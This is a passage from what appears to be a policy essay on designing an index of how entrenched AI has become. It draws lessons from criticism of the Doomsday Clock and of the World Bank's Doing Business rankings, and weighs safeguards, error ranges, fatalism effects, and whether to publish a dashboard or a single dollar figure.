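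Critics also object to the clock's scale. The clock has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight, and the New Statesman (2023) argues that a permanent red alert is no alert at all. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026) asks what a move from 89 seconds to midnight to 85 could mean, now that the clock covers several threats besides nuclear war. Each new warning has to move the clock closer to midnight, and little time is left. An entrenchment index that ran from 0 to 100, with 100 as the point of no return, would have the same problem, but an index measured in dollars would not.

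The main argument for the Doomsday Clock is that people notice it. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's head, Alexandra Bell, doubts that a written statement from scientists would reach as many people. The nuclear expert Joseph Cirincione says no other attempt has come close to matching the clock's influence, although he worries that it loses power when it is set so near midnight. Even a hostile article, The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, calls it an "amazingly successful public relations stunt".

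The effect of this attention on policy is much less clear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) says that the major powers became more aggressive after the previous year's warning. They might have behaved even worse without the warning, but that is hard to establish.

### Giving up and putting off

Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, argues that doomsday warnings may scare some people into activism and others into fatalism. An entrenchment index could do the same, and the fatalism could be self-fulfilling. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators favour a halt and a bill needs 51 votes. If a reading described as past the point of no return persuades five of them that a halt would fail, and they withdraw their support, the bill gets 50 votes and is defeated. The defeat would then seem to confirm the reading.

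Lenders could reinforce the effect. If they believed that governments could no longer order a halt, they would see less risk in AI companies and charge them lower interest. The companies could then build more data centres, which would make a halt more expensive.

A low reading could be just as harmful. The choice between halting now and waiting depends more on how fast halting is becoming harder than on how hard it is now, but a minister who saw only that entrenchment was "low" might decide there was no hurry.

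The strength of these effects is uncertain. Vaidyanathan notes that pictures of floods can make people more aware of climate change while weakening their belief that they can do anything about it. But the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals had some significant successes, so frightening messages do not always lead to resignation. A publisher could test this cheaply by showing different groups different versions of the same results and asking whether they think a halt is still possible.

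### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula with dated revisions | Changes of method made to get a preferred result | Known flaws remain until the next revision, and companies learn which disclosures count |
| Published raw data and code | Hidden changes and undetected mistakes | Licence fees, and the loss of sources who need secrecy |
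| Component scores beside the total | A rise in one part hiding a fall in another | Readers can quote whichever part suits them |
| Error ranges | Overreaction to small changes | Wide ranges are harder to report and easier to dismiss |
| No named threshold | Fatalism, complacency and lobbying over which side of the line a score falls | Less publicity, and somebody else may invent a threshold |

Changes to an entrenchment index's formula should take effect only in the following edition. Machen and colleagues found that Djankov rushed a new way of scoring investor protection into the 2020 edition of Doing Business after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, which this rule would have prevented. The index should also publish one year's results under both the old and new formulas, so that readers can separate a change in method from a change in AI entrenchment.

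Error ranges would have made the dispute over China's rank less important and given officials less reason to press for a higher one. The changes added less than a point to China's score, so with a margin of one point either way, 78th and 85th place would have been too close to tell apart.

Publishing all the raw data could do harm if the index included recovery times. A list of hospitals that could not work without AI would help anyone planning a cyberattack. The publisher should release totals for each sector and let only the auditors see the individual answers.

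Leaving out a threshold is the easiest decision, since there are no past halts from which to calculate one.

### A dashboard or a single number

A dashboard would show each component separately and leave out the total. Alfaro and colleagues recommended this for Doing Business because the weights were arbitrary and the ranking invited interference. Without a total, a company that inflated its announced plans would change only one figure, and readers could see from the others that construction had not followed. It would also avoid falsely implying agreement, when even indices of AI readiness often disagree.

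The main objection to publishing tables without a total or ranking is that few people read tables. Reviews in 2008 and 2013 had already raised objections to Doing Business's total and rankings, but the World Bank's management kept them, partly because it thought that competition over rank encouraged reform and that press coverage would fall without a ranking. Management also argued that somebody else would publish a ranking anyway. Alfaro and colleagues accept that this could happen but consider it an improvement, because they think governments would give an unofficial ranking less weight.

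The objection is weaker for AI entrenchment. The Doomsday Clock is meant for the general public, whereas legislators and treaty negotiators have staff who can read a table. Campaigners and journalists need something short, but it doesn't have to be a composite score. The publisher could lead with one sentence, such as (with invented figures) "a five-year worldwide halt ordered today would cost $80–120 billion", and put the dashboard directly below it. A newspaper could print that sentence as easily as an index value, and readers would know what it meant.

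Even this headline figure in dollars would attract pressure. It would leave out political resistance and the cost of withdrawing existing AI systems, but some readers would quote it as the full cost of stopping AI. Publishing it is less risky than publishing a score of 497, because anyone who disputes a dollar figure has to say which loss the publisher got wrong.
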